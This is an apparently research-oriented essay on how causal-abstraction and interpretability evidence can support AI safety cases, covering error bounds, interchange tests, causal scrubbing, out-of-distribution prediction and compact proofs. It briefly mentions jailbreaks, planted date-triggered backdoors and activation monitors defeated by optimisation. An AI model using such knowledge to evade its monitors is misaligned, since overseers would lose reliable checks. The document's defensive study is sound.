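Even if researchers agree on which alignment maps to allow, the matches they find in large models will rarely be perfect. A developer who reports an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 98% still has to explain how the other 2% affects safety. That depends on how often mismatches occur on users' requests, how much harm they can do, and whether someone can cause them on purpose.

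### Worst-case and average error

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) extended the theory of exact matches to high-level models that are only roughly right, which they think is the usual case in science. One of their examples is a climate model that reduces wind speeds and sea temperatures across a grid of the Pacific to two variables. The model identifies El Niño and predicts it fairly well, but not perfectly.

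To measure the error, we first choose a distance between high-level states, which is 0 when two states are the same. We then compare the two sides of the consistency equation for every listed intervention i, and take the largest gap:

d(L, H) = max over i of distance(τ(Run(L_i)), Run(H_ω(i)))

If the largest gap is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction of the network with error α. An α of 0 means an exact match.

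The choice of distance depends on what the model is for. Beckers and colleagues mention a researcher who wants to predict people's height but not their gender, and so gives errors about gender no weight. In a safety case, the distance should reflect harm. For example, we could score each answer from 0 to 1 by how much usable detail about nerve agents it contains. The distance would then be the difference between the score the high-level model predicts and the score of the network's answer.

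The largest gap may come from a very rare case, so Beckers and colleagues also define an average error and the probability that the error is at least β. The table compares two networks on 1,000 equally likely requests. Network A is off by 0.001 on every request, while network B is exactly right on 999 and off by 1 on the last.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 0.001 | 1 |
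| Average error | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Probability of an error of at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 |

The average is the same for both, but only network B ever gives a dangerous answer that the high-level model didn't predict.

We must also choose how to average over interventions. A room can be set to 70°F in many ways, including superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average comes out right. We don't usually consider that possibility, so Beckers and colleagues let us weight the low-level ways of carrying out a high-level intervention by how likely they are. This is sensible for a heater with a fan, which mixes the air, but less so for jailbreaks, because the people who write them look for the unusual low-level states that get little weight in the average.

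Errors can also grow when we move between levels. Suppose a developer finds a high-level description that exactly matches one network, then deploys a compressed copy whose low-level states differ from the original's by at most 0.002. Beckers and colleagues show that the high-level error is at most k × 0.002, where k is the largest factor by which translation to the high level magnifies a difference. If the threshold for refusal is 4 and compression lowers the refusal feature from 4.001 to 3.999, the copy complies where the original refused. That is a high-level difference of 1, so k is at least 500, and the bound is too loose to rule out a change from refusal to compliance.

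### The limit on a certificate

Suppose a developer proves that a high-level model never gives dangerous help, and then argues that the network is safe because it behaves like that model. We can calculate how much this argument can establish. Take a request at random from those the certificate covers. If the network fails on it, either the high-level model gives the same output and fails too, or the two disagree. Therefore:

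P(network fails) ≤ P(high-level model fails) + P(the two disagree)

The inequality holds whether or not the events are independent, but all three probabilities must refer to the same requests.

If the network and the high-level model disagree on 1% of requests, the certificate can't guarantee a failure rate below 1%, even if the high-level model is perfect. For a service that receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day, that allows 100 failures a day. The actual rate may be lower, since some disagreements are harmless, as when the network refuses a request that the high-level model would answer. A developer could count only the harmful disagreements, in which the network fails and the high-level model doesn't. But if the high-level model is perfect, these are all of the network's failures, and a tester could count them without a high-level model.

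The choice of requests on which to measure disagreement matters as much as the rate. If those 10,000 dangerous requests arrive among 100 million in total, the network could answer every one of them and still agree with the high-level model on 99.99% of all traffic. The developer should therefore measure disagreement on dangerous requests alone.

By the 3/n rule, it takes about three million tests without a mismatch to show with 95% confidence that the mismatch rate is below one in a million. A single mismatch raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tests. The tests must also be independent, so three million rewordings of a thousand prompts would not be enough. If an automated judge compares the outputs and misses a fifth of the mismatches, three million tests with no detected mismatch support a bound of only 1.25 in a million.

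### What internal tests add

The inequality requires agreement only on outputs, so a tester with no access to the network's internals can run the network and the high-level model on the same requests and compare the results. IIA doesn't measure the disagreement rate in the inequality, because it is calculated over interventions rather than requests. For example, the yes/no model of the network that returns the larger of two numbers gives the right output for every input, so its disagreement rate is 0, but it fails some swaps.

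Swaps also make a test set look larger than it is. A thousand requests form almost a million ordered pairs of base and source, but the set still contains only a thousand independent requests. If one request in 1,000 triggers an exception, there is a 37% chance that no request in the set does.

Internal interventions can also give us grounds for extrapolation. If the network reaches its answers by the steps in the high-level model, we have some reason to expect the two to agree on requests nobody has tried. Interventions can also shorten a proof, because someone who knows which parts of the network produce its answers may be able to put a rough bound on the rest. Both benefits require an argument beyond a high IIA.

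There is also evidence that reading a model's activations doesn't necessarily improve predictions of its behaviour. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and tests explanations of it by editing the prompts. AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results of these experiments no better than agents that had only the transcript. A developer who wants credit for internal evidence should therefore show that it improves predictions, although this result doesn't show that interventions on activations are useless.

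### Error bounds that hold while testing continues

Researchers often report IIA as a single figure, with no margin of error. They may also check the results during testing and stop when the figure looks good, which makes them more likely to report one that is high by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses both problems. The evaluator first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how often each should occur. The method then gives a range for the average score that remains valid no matter how often the evaluator checks the results or when testing stops.

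The more efficient version works by betting. For each possible value of the true disagreement rate, a program keeps an imaginary bank balance and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting amount. So the evaluator can rule out a value once its balance reaches that level.

Asiaee tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The proposed explanations were simplified networks that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of the kept units between two images and compared the simplified network's answer with the original's. The best explanation kept the 256 units whose activations varied most:

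| Chance of swapping each unit | Estimated agreement | Tests needed to certify 90% | Tests needed to certify 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.0% | 64 | 252 |
| 50% | 68.9% | Not certified | Not certified |

A simpler method that doesn't account for how much the scores vary needed 1,141 and 6,888 tests for the two certificates in the first row. No simplified network reached 90% with the heavier swaps.

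The explanation is the same in both rows, so "99% agreement" means little unless the developer also states which interventions it used. Neither swap rate reflects anything users do. To use the failure inequality, the developer would have to test ordinary requests without swaps, and could treat the swap results as separate evidence about the mechanism.

Asiaee's thresholds are also far below what many safety cases need. Because the program limits the size of each bet, ruling out a disagreement rate of m takes about 6/m tests even when no mismatch occurs. This fits the results for an untouched copy of the network, which needed 64 tests to reach the 90% threshold and 125 to reach 95%. A bound of one in a million would take about six million tests without a mismatch, twice as many as if the evaluator fixed the number of tests in advance.

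The method also lets evaluators concentrate tests on suspected failures and then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original mixture. In Asiaee's experiments, this didn't reduce the number of tests needed. To show that a poor explanation scored below 70%, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 tests, while a version that learned from earlier failures needed 118. To certify a borderline explanation at 90%, ordinary sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests and the other version needed 3,800.

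A second experiment tested GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Researchers had proposed that 13 attention heads, components that move information between words, are mainly responsible for this behavior. Copying those heads' activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt restored an average of 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name, and 357 tests were enough to certify a restoration of at least 95%. The remaining 2.8% is a loss of preference rather than a rate of wrong answers, so it can't be used in the failure inequality.

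Asiaee states that the method estimates a score and doesn't show that the explanation captures the network's causal structure. A contrived alignment map could receive an excellent certificate.

### Finding the inputs on which an explanation works

An average can combine inputs on which an explanation works almost perfectly with others on which it fails. Li and colleagues separate them in four steps:

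1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment between the network and the high-level model.
3. Link two inputs if swapping activity between them, in either direction, has the predicted effect. Then look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 Small learned to evaluate "(A and B) or C". One place in the network seemed to hold the final answer, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. The inputs for which this explanation worked were mostly ones where "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. The network was probably storing C there, and the 22% of failures came from a mistake in the explanation rather than from noise.

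In the second experiment, a Gemma model answered questions on lists of ten statements about, for example, who filled a cup with which drink. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. This held for the first three statements and the last, but not for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which the hypothesis had an IIA of 98%.

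In the third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of a Llama model that stores the language spoken in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within each of two buckets, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities. The high scores are weak evidence because a variable with no effect would get them too. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing. They conclude that the alignment failed to capture language in general. Anyone who reports a high score within a bucket should also check that some of its swaps were supposed to change the answer.

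A developer could narrow a certificate by letting the model answer only requests that the classifier puts in a well-explained bucket. But the classifier's mistakes then count towards the mismatch. If 1% of the requests it admits belong elsewhere, and the explanation may fail on all of them, the limit is again about 1 in 100. In the language experiment, the classifier was 90% accurate.

Li and colleagues first discard the inputs that the network answers wrongly so that they can study the explanation separately, which is reasonable for their purpose. In a safety case, though, the discarded inputs would include the dangerous requests that the network answered, so the developer would have to put them back before estimating any failure rate.

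### Whether the scores track the truth

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether metrics can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. It uses ten systems whose correct explanations were already known, including a gas of simulated particles, described at the high level by the gas laws; a simulation of the transistors in a 1970s microprocessor, described by its instructions; and a small transformer compiled from a known sorting program. For each system, the paper also creates broken versions of the explanation or the system, then compares more than thirty metrics.

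Metrics based on matching outputs, statistical information or similar representations were unreliable. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best, but not equally well. In six further tests, the broken explanation either fitted ordinary data as well as the correct one or failed only under particular interventions. IIA distinguished the two explanations in only two of these tests. Only the researchers' own metric, causal abstraction error (CAE), succeeded in all six. CAE averages the mismatch over many interventions and adds random noise to the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Without the noise, it missed two of the broken explanations.

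Adding noise to the omitted parts helps catch explanations that ignore something important, but it can be too strict. CAE would report an error even for the circuit that exactly matches the pair-comparison network on 0/1 inputs, because noise in the omitted units K₁ to K₄ can change the answer. This is a false alarm unless the safety case covers faults or edits in those units.

For most systems, Méloux and colleagues needed only about 30 interventions to detect a broken explanation, because those explanations were often wrong. In one experiment, though, a false explanation of the sorting transformer gave the wrong answer only when the first item in a list was the smallest, which happens in one in ℓ lists of length ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect it reliably rose in proportion to ℓ. In general, finding an error that affects a fraction p of cases takes on the order of 1/p interventions.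 That number doesn't depend on the size of the network, which helps when testing large models, but an error that occurs once in a million cases still takes millions of interventions to find.

These results validate CAE as a way to reject bad explanations, but not as a safety threshold. Méloux and colleagues counted a metric as correct on a valid explanation if the normalised error was at most 0.10, which would be far too lax for a claim about nerve agents. They also used averages, which are easier to estimate than the worst case used in some earlier metrics.

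### Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing is another popular way to test an explanation. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). Suppose the hypothesis is that a group of activations records only whether a request is dangerous. Scrubbing replaces those activations with activations from another request, chosen at random from those with the same classification. If the hypothesis implies that an activation is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces it with one from any request. It makes these replacements along every path through the network at once, then checks whether average performance has changed.

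Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. The most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the network's performance, and two less detailed ones recovered 84% and 88%. In another small model, a simple account of induction (continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text) recovered 35%, and a more complicated account recovered 86%.

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later commented that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to stop working on it a few months later. He doubts that researchers will produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, and would rather judge methods by how well they do on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that explanations of some toy models had held up well under scrubbing.

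Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the result unchanged, while interchange tests also make swaps that should change it. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) found that each method accepts some hypotheses that the other rejects.

The network that returns the larger of two numbers shows how scrubbing can be too lenient. Suppose we hypothesize that each of its three activations stores both inputs, and that the output is the larger of the two numbers stored in Y₃. Scrubbing can replace an activation only with its value on an identical pair of inputs, so nothing changes and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. In an interchange test, we copy Y₃ from a run on (10, 3) into a run on (3, 5). Under the hypothesis, the output should be 10, but the network returns ½(0 + 2 + 13) = 7.5.

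Scrubbing can also be stricter than interchange tests. In an interchange test, an activation has one value in each run, and every later part of the network reads that value. Scrubbing treats each path separately, so two later parts can read the same activation as if it came from different inputs. If the network misbehaves only on such mixtures, the hypothesis can pass every interchange test and fail scrubbing. That failure may not matter for a certificate about ordinary use, because no request produces the mixture.

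More important for safety, scrubbing compares average performance, so errors can cancel. Scheurer and colleagues found false positives of this kind in artificial examples with known answers (*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, 2023). Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests about nerve agents and 90% of requests about explosives, and the two kinds are equally common. If scrubbing changes the rates to 80% and 100%, the average is still 90%, although at least a tenth of the responses have changed. Interchange tests would count those changes because they compare results one at a time.

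Passing both tests is better evidence than passing either alone, but neither gives a worst-case guarantee. Redwood Research suggested letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis where it would change the scrubbed behaviour most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar idea to break a model's weights into components. It removes supposedly unimportant components at random and, because there are too many combinations to try them all, also searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage.

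### Setting the tolerance

For an average-case claim, a developer can work backwards from the harm that the safety case allows:

tolerable disagreement = allowed chance of harm ÷ (number of uses × chance that a mismatch causes harm)

RobotCorp's draft safety case allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm over three months. If its coding agent carries out 1,000 tasks a day, it will carry out about 90,000 in that time. If every mismatch caused unacceptable harm, the tolerable mismatch rate would be about one in a billion, and showing that the agent meets it would take 2.7 billion tests without a mismatch. If only one mismatch in 10,000 caused such harm, the tolerable rate would be about one in 90,000, and 270,000 such tests would be enough. The tolerable rate depends heavily on how often a mismatch leads to harm, which none of these metrics measures. Records of past incidents and tests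 of the surrounding safeguards could help to estimate this.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Suppose tests on ordinary requests put the mismatch rate at no more than one in a million, but one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker who can reliably trigger a mismatch. The overall rate could then be about 100 times higher than the bound. A developer would need evidence about how many attackers to expect and how often they succeed, and both can change as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak.

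A worst-case claim holds if the mismatch is smaller than the safety margin on every request, however rare. Suppose a high-level model predicts that, on every dangerous request, the network's score for refusing exceeds its score for complying by at least 2. If the worst-case error in that difference is 1.5, the network still scores refusing at least 0.5 higher, so it never complies. An average error of 0.01 doesn't guarantee this, because the error could be 3 on one request in 300.

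An adversarial search can refute a worst-case claim by finding a single error larger than the margin. If the search finds none, the claim remains unproven, because a better search might find one. To establish the claim, the developer has to check every case or prove a bound that covers them all.

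## Whether an explanation holds on inputs nobody tested

Error estimates describe inputs like the ones testers used. The failures that are most important to rule out in a safety case tend to happen on other inputs, such as a jailbreak in a style nobody has tried or a task that puts an agent in an unfamiliar situation. A record of past behaviour gives little guidance about these inputs. A high-level explanation adds little to the safety case unless it predicts behaviour on them better than that record does.

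Geiger and colleagues use the pair-comparison task to illustrate the hope that an explanation will hold on untested inputs. Suppose a child solves the task for shapes and faces by deciding whether each pair matches and then comparing the two decisions. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we would expect the child to solve it for arrows too. A child who failed would have learned something narrower than "same" and "different". Similarly, a search for a causal variable in a neural network may find one that the network uses only on the inputs the researchers searched with.

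### An explanation that fits only the tested inputs

This can happen even when a match is exact, as in a very small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network copies x₁ into x₃ and x₂ into x₄, then outputs x₃, so x₂ has no effect on the output. Testers have tried only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Someone proposes a high-level model with three variables in a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, each copying the one before. They align Y₁ with x₂, Y₂ with x₃ and Y₃ with the network's output. This model wrongly makes x₂ the cause of the output, but it passes every test on the two inputs.

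| Input | Intervention | High-level prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set x₃ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set x₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), untested | None | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1), untested | None | 1 | 0 |

The same can happen when a network's refusals depend on a request's wording. Let x₁ be 1 if the request contains alarming words, let x₂ be 1 if it is dangerous, and let an output of 1 be a refusal. If x₁ and x₂ are equal for every request in a benchmark, the explanation "the network refuses because the request is dangerous" passes every test, but the network complies with (0, 1), a dangerous request in harmless-sounding words.

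One proposed repair is to include the input condition in the explanation, as in "when x₁ = x₂, the output follows x₂". This statement is true, and an explanation limited to ordinary inputs is still useful, since networks often learn mechanisms that work on nearly all ordinary inputs and fail on contrived ones. The objection is that the amended explanation predicts the output correctly but still misdescribes the mechanism. It suggests that x₂ affects the output, when x₂ does nothing even on the input (1, 1).

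Correct predictions on inputs that meet a stated condition would be enough for a certificate, and a filter could reject any input that violated the condition. But the condition is hard to find, because the tested inputs have many properties in common and the results don't show that x₁ = x₂ is the one that matters. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained to recognise well-explained inputs are an attempt to learn the condition from data, but they make mistakes.

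More tests of the same kind can't establish whether an explanation holds on untested inputs. For any network and any set of tested inputs, we can describe a second network that gives the same results on those inputs and adds 1 to every other result. Extrapolating therefore requires an assumption about how the network works. Interventions can sometimes check that assumption. In a larger network, the signals for alarming words and for danger would be internal, so an engineer could set one without the other even if nobody could think of a prompt that separates them. But those settings may not be among the listed interventions, in which case the developer has to decide to go beyond the list.

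According to *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), exact abstractions assume a fixed environment, while a stricter notion from Beckers and Halpern requires consistency in every possible environment. A safety case needs consistency in every environment within its scope, which falls between the two.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee. Its method searches for a circuit on many random subsamples of the data and keeps the components that appear often enough, which provably survive a limited number of changes to the data. This check is sensible because an explanation that a few examples can overturn is unlikely to hold elsewhere. But if x₁ = x₂ in nearly all the examples, the search could consistently attribute the model's behavior to x₂ when the model uses x₁.

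### Predicting mistakes from internal causes

The best evidence that explanations can predict behaviour on new inputs comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They gave an 8-billion-weight Llama model five tasks, changed prompt details that shouldn't matter, and tried to predict which answers would be wrong.

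One task asks whether a price, say $5, lies between two others, say $3 and $8. The high-level model has two yes/no variables, one for whether the price is above the lower bound and one for whether it is below the upper bound. The main prediction method, counterfactual simulation, has four steps:

1. Use distributed alignment search, on questions the model answers correctly, to find where its activations hold each variable.
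2. Run the model on a new question and record the activity there.
3. Insert that activity into runs on other questions, all of which the model answered correctly.
4. Count how often the results match the high-level model's predictions.

If the new question gave the variable a clear value, that value should work in other contexts too. If the value doesn't work there, the model probably didn't solve the question in its usual way, and its answer is suspect.

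Huang and colleagues compared this with two methods that need no causal explanation. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a probe they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

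On the original price questions, the probe scored highest, at 0.955, against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation and 0.804 for confidence. Replacing the dollar signs with lira signs lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The probe's score then fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.856. A developer who had chosen a method by its results on the original questions would have picked the probe, which was a worse choice than counterfactual simulation for the lira questions.

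| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range: new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Picking the right name: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Naming a city's country: unusual examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: a distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
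| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter: rephrased question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes to the inputs that Huang and colleagues tried. The Harry Potter task is the closest to a safety problem, because the prompt tells the model not to reveal what it knows about the books and the causal variable is whether it refuses. The results are weakest on this task. Confidence did better on longer passages, and counterfactual simulation's lead on rephrased questions is smaller than the variation between runs. Causal methods had their clearest advantage on tasks with a known algorithm, which refusal lacks. The changes were also designed to leave the correct way to do each task intact, and people who write jailbreaks aren't limited to such changes.

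*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested these methods on computer code. Two language models wrote programs and judged whether their own programs were correct, and each method predicted which verdicts to trust. The comparison included Huang and colleagues' less compute-intensive method, value probing, which reads the variable's value directly from the activations that the alignment search located.

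The result partly held for Qwen3-Coder. When the programming language changed, both causal methods averaged 0.728, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe and 0.643 for confidence. Most of the gain came from recognising problems on which the model judges badly, not from spotting individual mistakes. For gpt-oss-20b, the causal methods had no significant lead. When the test moved from competition puzzles to practical programming tasks, the causal methods scored between 0.45 and 0.49 for Qwen3-Coder, slightly worse than guessing.

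Campos and colleagues also found that high interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) did not guarantee useful predictions. In some layers of gpt-oss-20b, IIA was above 90%, but after a change of language the located activations predicted no better than random directions. In two earlier layers, IIA was only 54% to 64%, yet the predictions were better. Huang and colleagues had already found that some early layers combine high IIA with poor prediction. A variable can control the model's answer without indicating whether the answer is right. A developer who wants to rely on an explanation for new inputs therefore has to test its predictions on new inputs.

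### When the same behaviour takes another route

An explanation can also fail on another input even when the behaviour stays the same. Because of multiple realisation, the network may reach the same output through different activations. List and Menzies would count that in favour of the high-level cause, but an explanation that names particular activations no longer describes how the network produces the output.

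In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-weight model on recalling facts, replacing the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer, and some late layers that normally lower that answer's score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so a replacement that would otherwise lower the score by 10 points would lower it by about 3.

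Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no new route opens when this happens. They studied four models judging statements true or false, in which one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the strength λ of that signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much another part of the model contributed to the right verdict:

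E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is absent, and γ measures its response to the signal. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the part contributes −2 normally, 1 when the signal is absent and 4 when it is reversed. The part normally opposes the signal, and removing the signal removes that opposition, which can look like a backup switching on. Of 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning their γ was negative.

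If that is right, a fuller explanation could include the compensation in advance. But the line holds only within the signal's natural range, and the evidence comes from a simple verdict task and one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 Small. Backups are easy to miss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing attention heads one at a time from GPT-2 Small barely distinguished eight known backups from other heads, with an AUROC of 0.60. Measuring how much the heads' importance grew after the three main heads were removed raised the AUROC to 0.94. A developer looking for alternative routes should therefore disable the main route first.

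Compensation can also happen when nothing is removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found it in a small Pythia model after some heads' weights were stored at low precision, though with deliberately poor settings.

Backups for refusal are welcome because they keep the model safe when one component fails. But if a dangerous capability has backups, disabling its main route may not remove it, and a monitor on that route may miss the others. Researchers have also defeated activation monitors by optimising against them, so a model can behave abnormally even when the monitor's reading is normal.

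### What a new version does to a certificate

Developers regularly fine-tune models after release, and each level of description loses something when they do. A proof about the weights no longer applies at all, because it covers only one set of values, and someone has to redo or extend it when those values change.

At the level of features, the evidence is mixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) kept probes fixed while small amounts of refusal training changed the model. On one Qwen model, standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale where 100 is perfect), but running the model at lower precision caused no comparable drop. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with a constant shift, fitted on activations from before and after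 that training, restored them in all nine cases, so the information was still present but represented differently. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can also keep working after distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

Whether a probe still works later in training also depends on its design. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one design fitted partway through training still scored about 0.75 on the final model, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

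An edit to a model's weights can also survive further training while much of its effect on behaviour is lost. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to change their behaviour, then trained them further on ordinary data. One behaviour lost an average of 69% of the change under one form of training, but only 2% under another. Across all runs, training undid only 0.4% of the edit itself. A developer who built in a safeguard this way and later checked only that the edit was still there could wrongly conclude that the safeguard still worked. Glass and colleagues recommend validating the behaviour again after any further training.

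Judging whether sparse autoencoder features persist between versions of a model requires a baseline, because autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders for the same Llama model, differing only in their random starting values, shared 30% of their features. Under a stricter matching rule, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found fewer than 4%. If a developer compares two versions of a model and finds 30% of features in common, the model may have hardly changed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests comparing the subspaces that groups of features span, which are more reproducible than single features.

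*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that the connections in a circuit changed two to three times as much as its components during fine-tuning on mathematical tasks. A fine-tuned model could therefore have almost the same components as the original but a different circuit.

A claim about the algorithm is more likely to survive further training than a claim about specific activations, because "classify, then refuse" doesn't specify which activations do the classifying. The developer still has to find the variables again in the new version and repeat the interventions. Geiger and colleagues add that explaining a system's behaviour as it is trained further generally requires some account of how it learns, as well as what it computes now. Old behavioural results don't carry over to the new version either, but they are the easiest evidence to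 renew because the developer can rerun the same tests without referring to the model's internals.

### Experiments that would settle the matter

The most direct experiment would be a forecasting contest about refusals. Two teams would get a model's behavioural record, and one would also get an explanation of the model's internals that states which inputs it applies to. Outsiders would choose new inputs, including harmless rewordings, unfamiliar languages and jailbreaks, and both teams would predict the model's responses before anyone ran it on them. The result is hard to guess, because Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from tools for reading activations, while Huang and colleagues found a large benefit on narrow tasks.

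Some of the models should contain planted exceptions, like the date-triggered vulnerabilities in Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. The organisers would then know where each explanation fails and could check whether the second team noticed this before seeing the trigger.

To test whether an explanation persists across versions of a model, researchers could fix the explanation and its alignment map on one version, fine-tune copies on different data, and record for each copy whether the old map still works, whether a refitted map works, and whether the behaviour has changed. As a baseline, they should also refit the map on an untrained network of the same design.

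If the team with the explanation predicted jailbreaks better across several families of models, developers could cite explanations as evidence about untested inputs. If that team predicted better only on harmless rewordings, an explanation could support claims about how a model behaves with ordinary users, but not with attackers.

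## What it costs to prove safety from the weights

A proof from the weights covers every input in a stated set, including jailbreaks nobody has tried, and doesn't ask a reviewer to trust a feature or an algorithm. It starts from the numbers in the released file and derives a limit on what the network can do with them. The theorem usually has this form:

average of f(t, M(t)) over the inputs t in D ≥ b

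M is the network with its actual weights, D is the distribution of inputs (which ones can occur and how often), f scores the network's output, and b is the bound. Suppose D contains only dangerous requests and f gives 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Then b = 1 means the network refuses every request in D, and b = 0.95 means it may answer up to 5% of them.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This is sound because it requires no extrapolation, but it soon becomes impractical as inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 64 numbers, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences of length four, and a computer can check them all. There are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ sequences of length ten, and checking a million per second would take about 36,500 years. Language models have far larger vocabularies and read far longer inputs.

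### Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a network's mechanism could shorten a proof of its performance. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no other layers, and on average they were right on 99.92% of all sequences. The head gave larger numbers more attention, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copied what it attended to into the output.

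Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any network of this design. They measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program needs.

One strategy replaces each sequence with simpler ones that contain only its largest number, its last number and one other. For (12, 40, 7, 25), these include (12, 40, 12, 25) and (7, 40, 7, 25). If the network gets all the simpler sequences right, it must get the original right too. Many originals share the same simpler sequences, so the program has far fewer cases to check. Its work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. "Sub-cubic" strategies save more work by using the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of the number.

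| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on one minor part | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than checking every sequence, and its bound is fewer than five percentage points lower. Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still need to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, given the structure the proof assumes. Checking every sequence leaves about a billion, since the network gives 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000. In general, proofs that used more of the mechanism were shorter. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for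 networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern.

For a safety case, though, the gap between 95.3% and 99.92% is large. The proof allows an error rate of 4.7%, almost 60 times the actual rate of 0.08%. Ten thousand random tests would probably find about eight errors, which would put the rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Unlike random testing, the proof certifies particular sequences, and the network can't fail on those even if an attacker chooses the input.

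### How small errors add up

The algebraic trick in the table doubles the bound without making the proof longer. For example, suppose the network is right whenever f + g is positive, and both f and g depend on a variable y. When y = 0, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. When y = 1, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. So the sum is always at least 9.

Finding the minimums of f and g separately takes less work and gives 0 and −1. The bound on the sum is then −1, which doesn't rule out an error. The bound is this low because it combines the minimum of f, which occurs when y = 1, with the minimum of g, which occurs when y = 0. We can improve it by moving g's average for each value of y into f before taking the two minimums. The new f is 10 for both values of y, what remains of g is at least −1, and the bound is 9.

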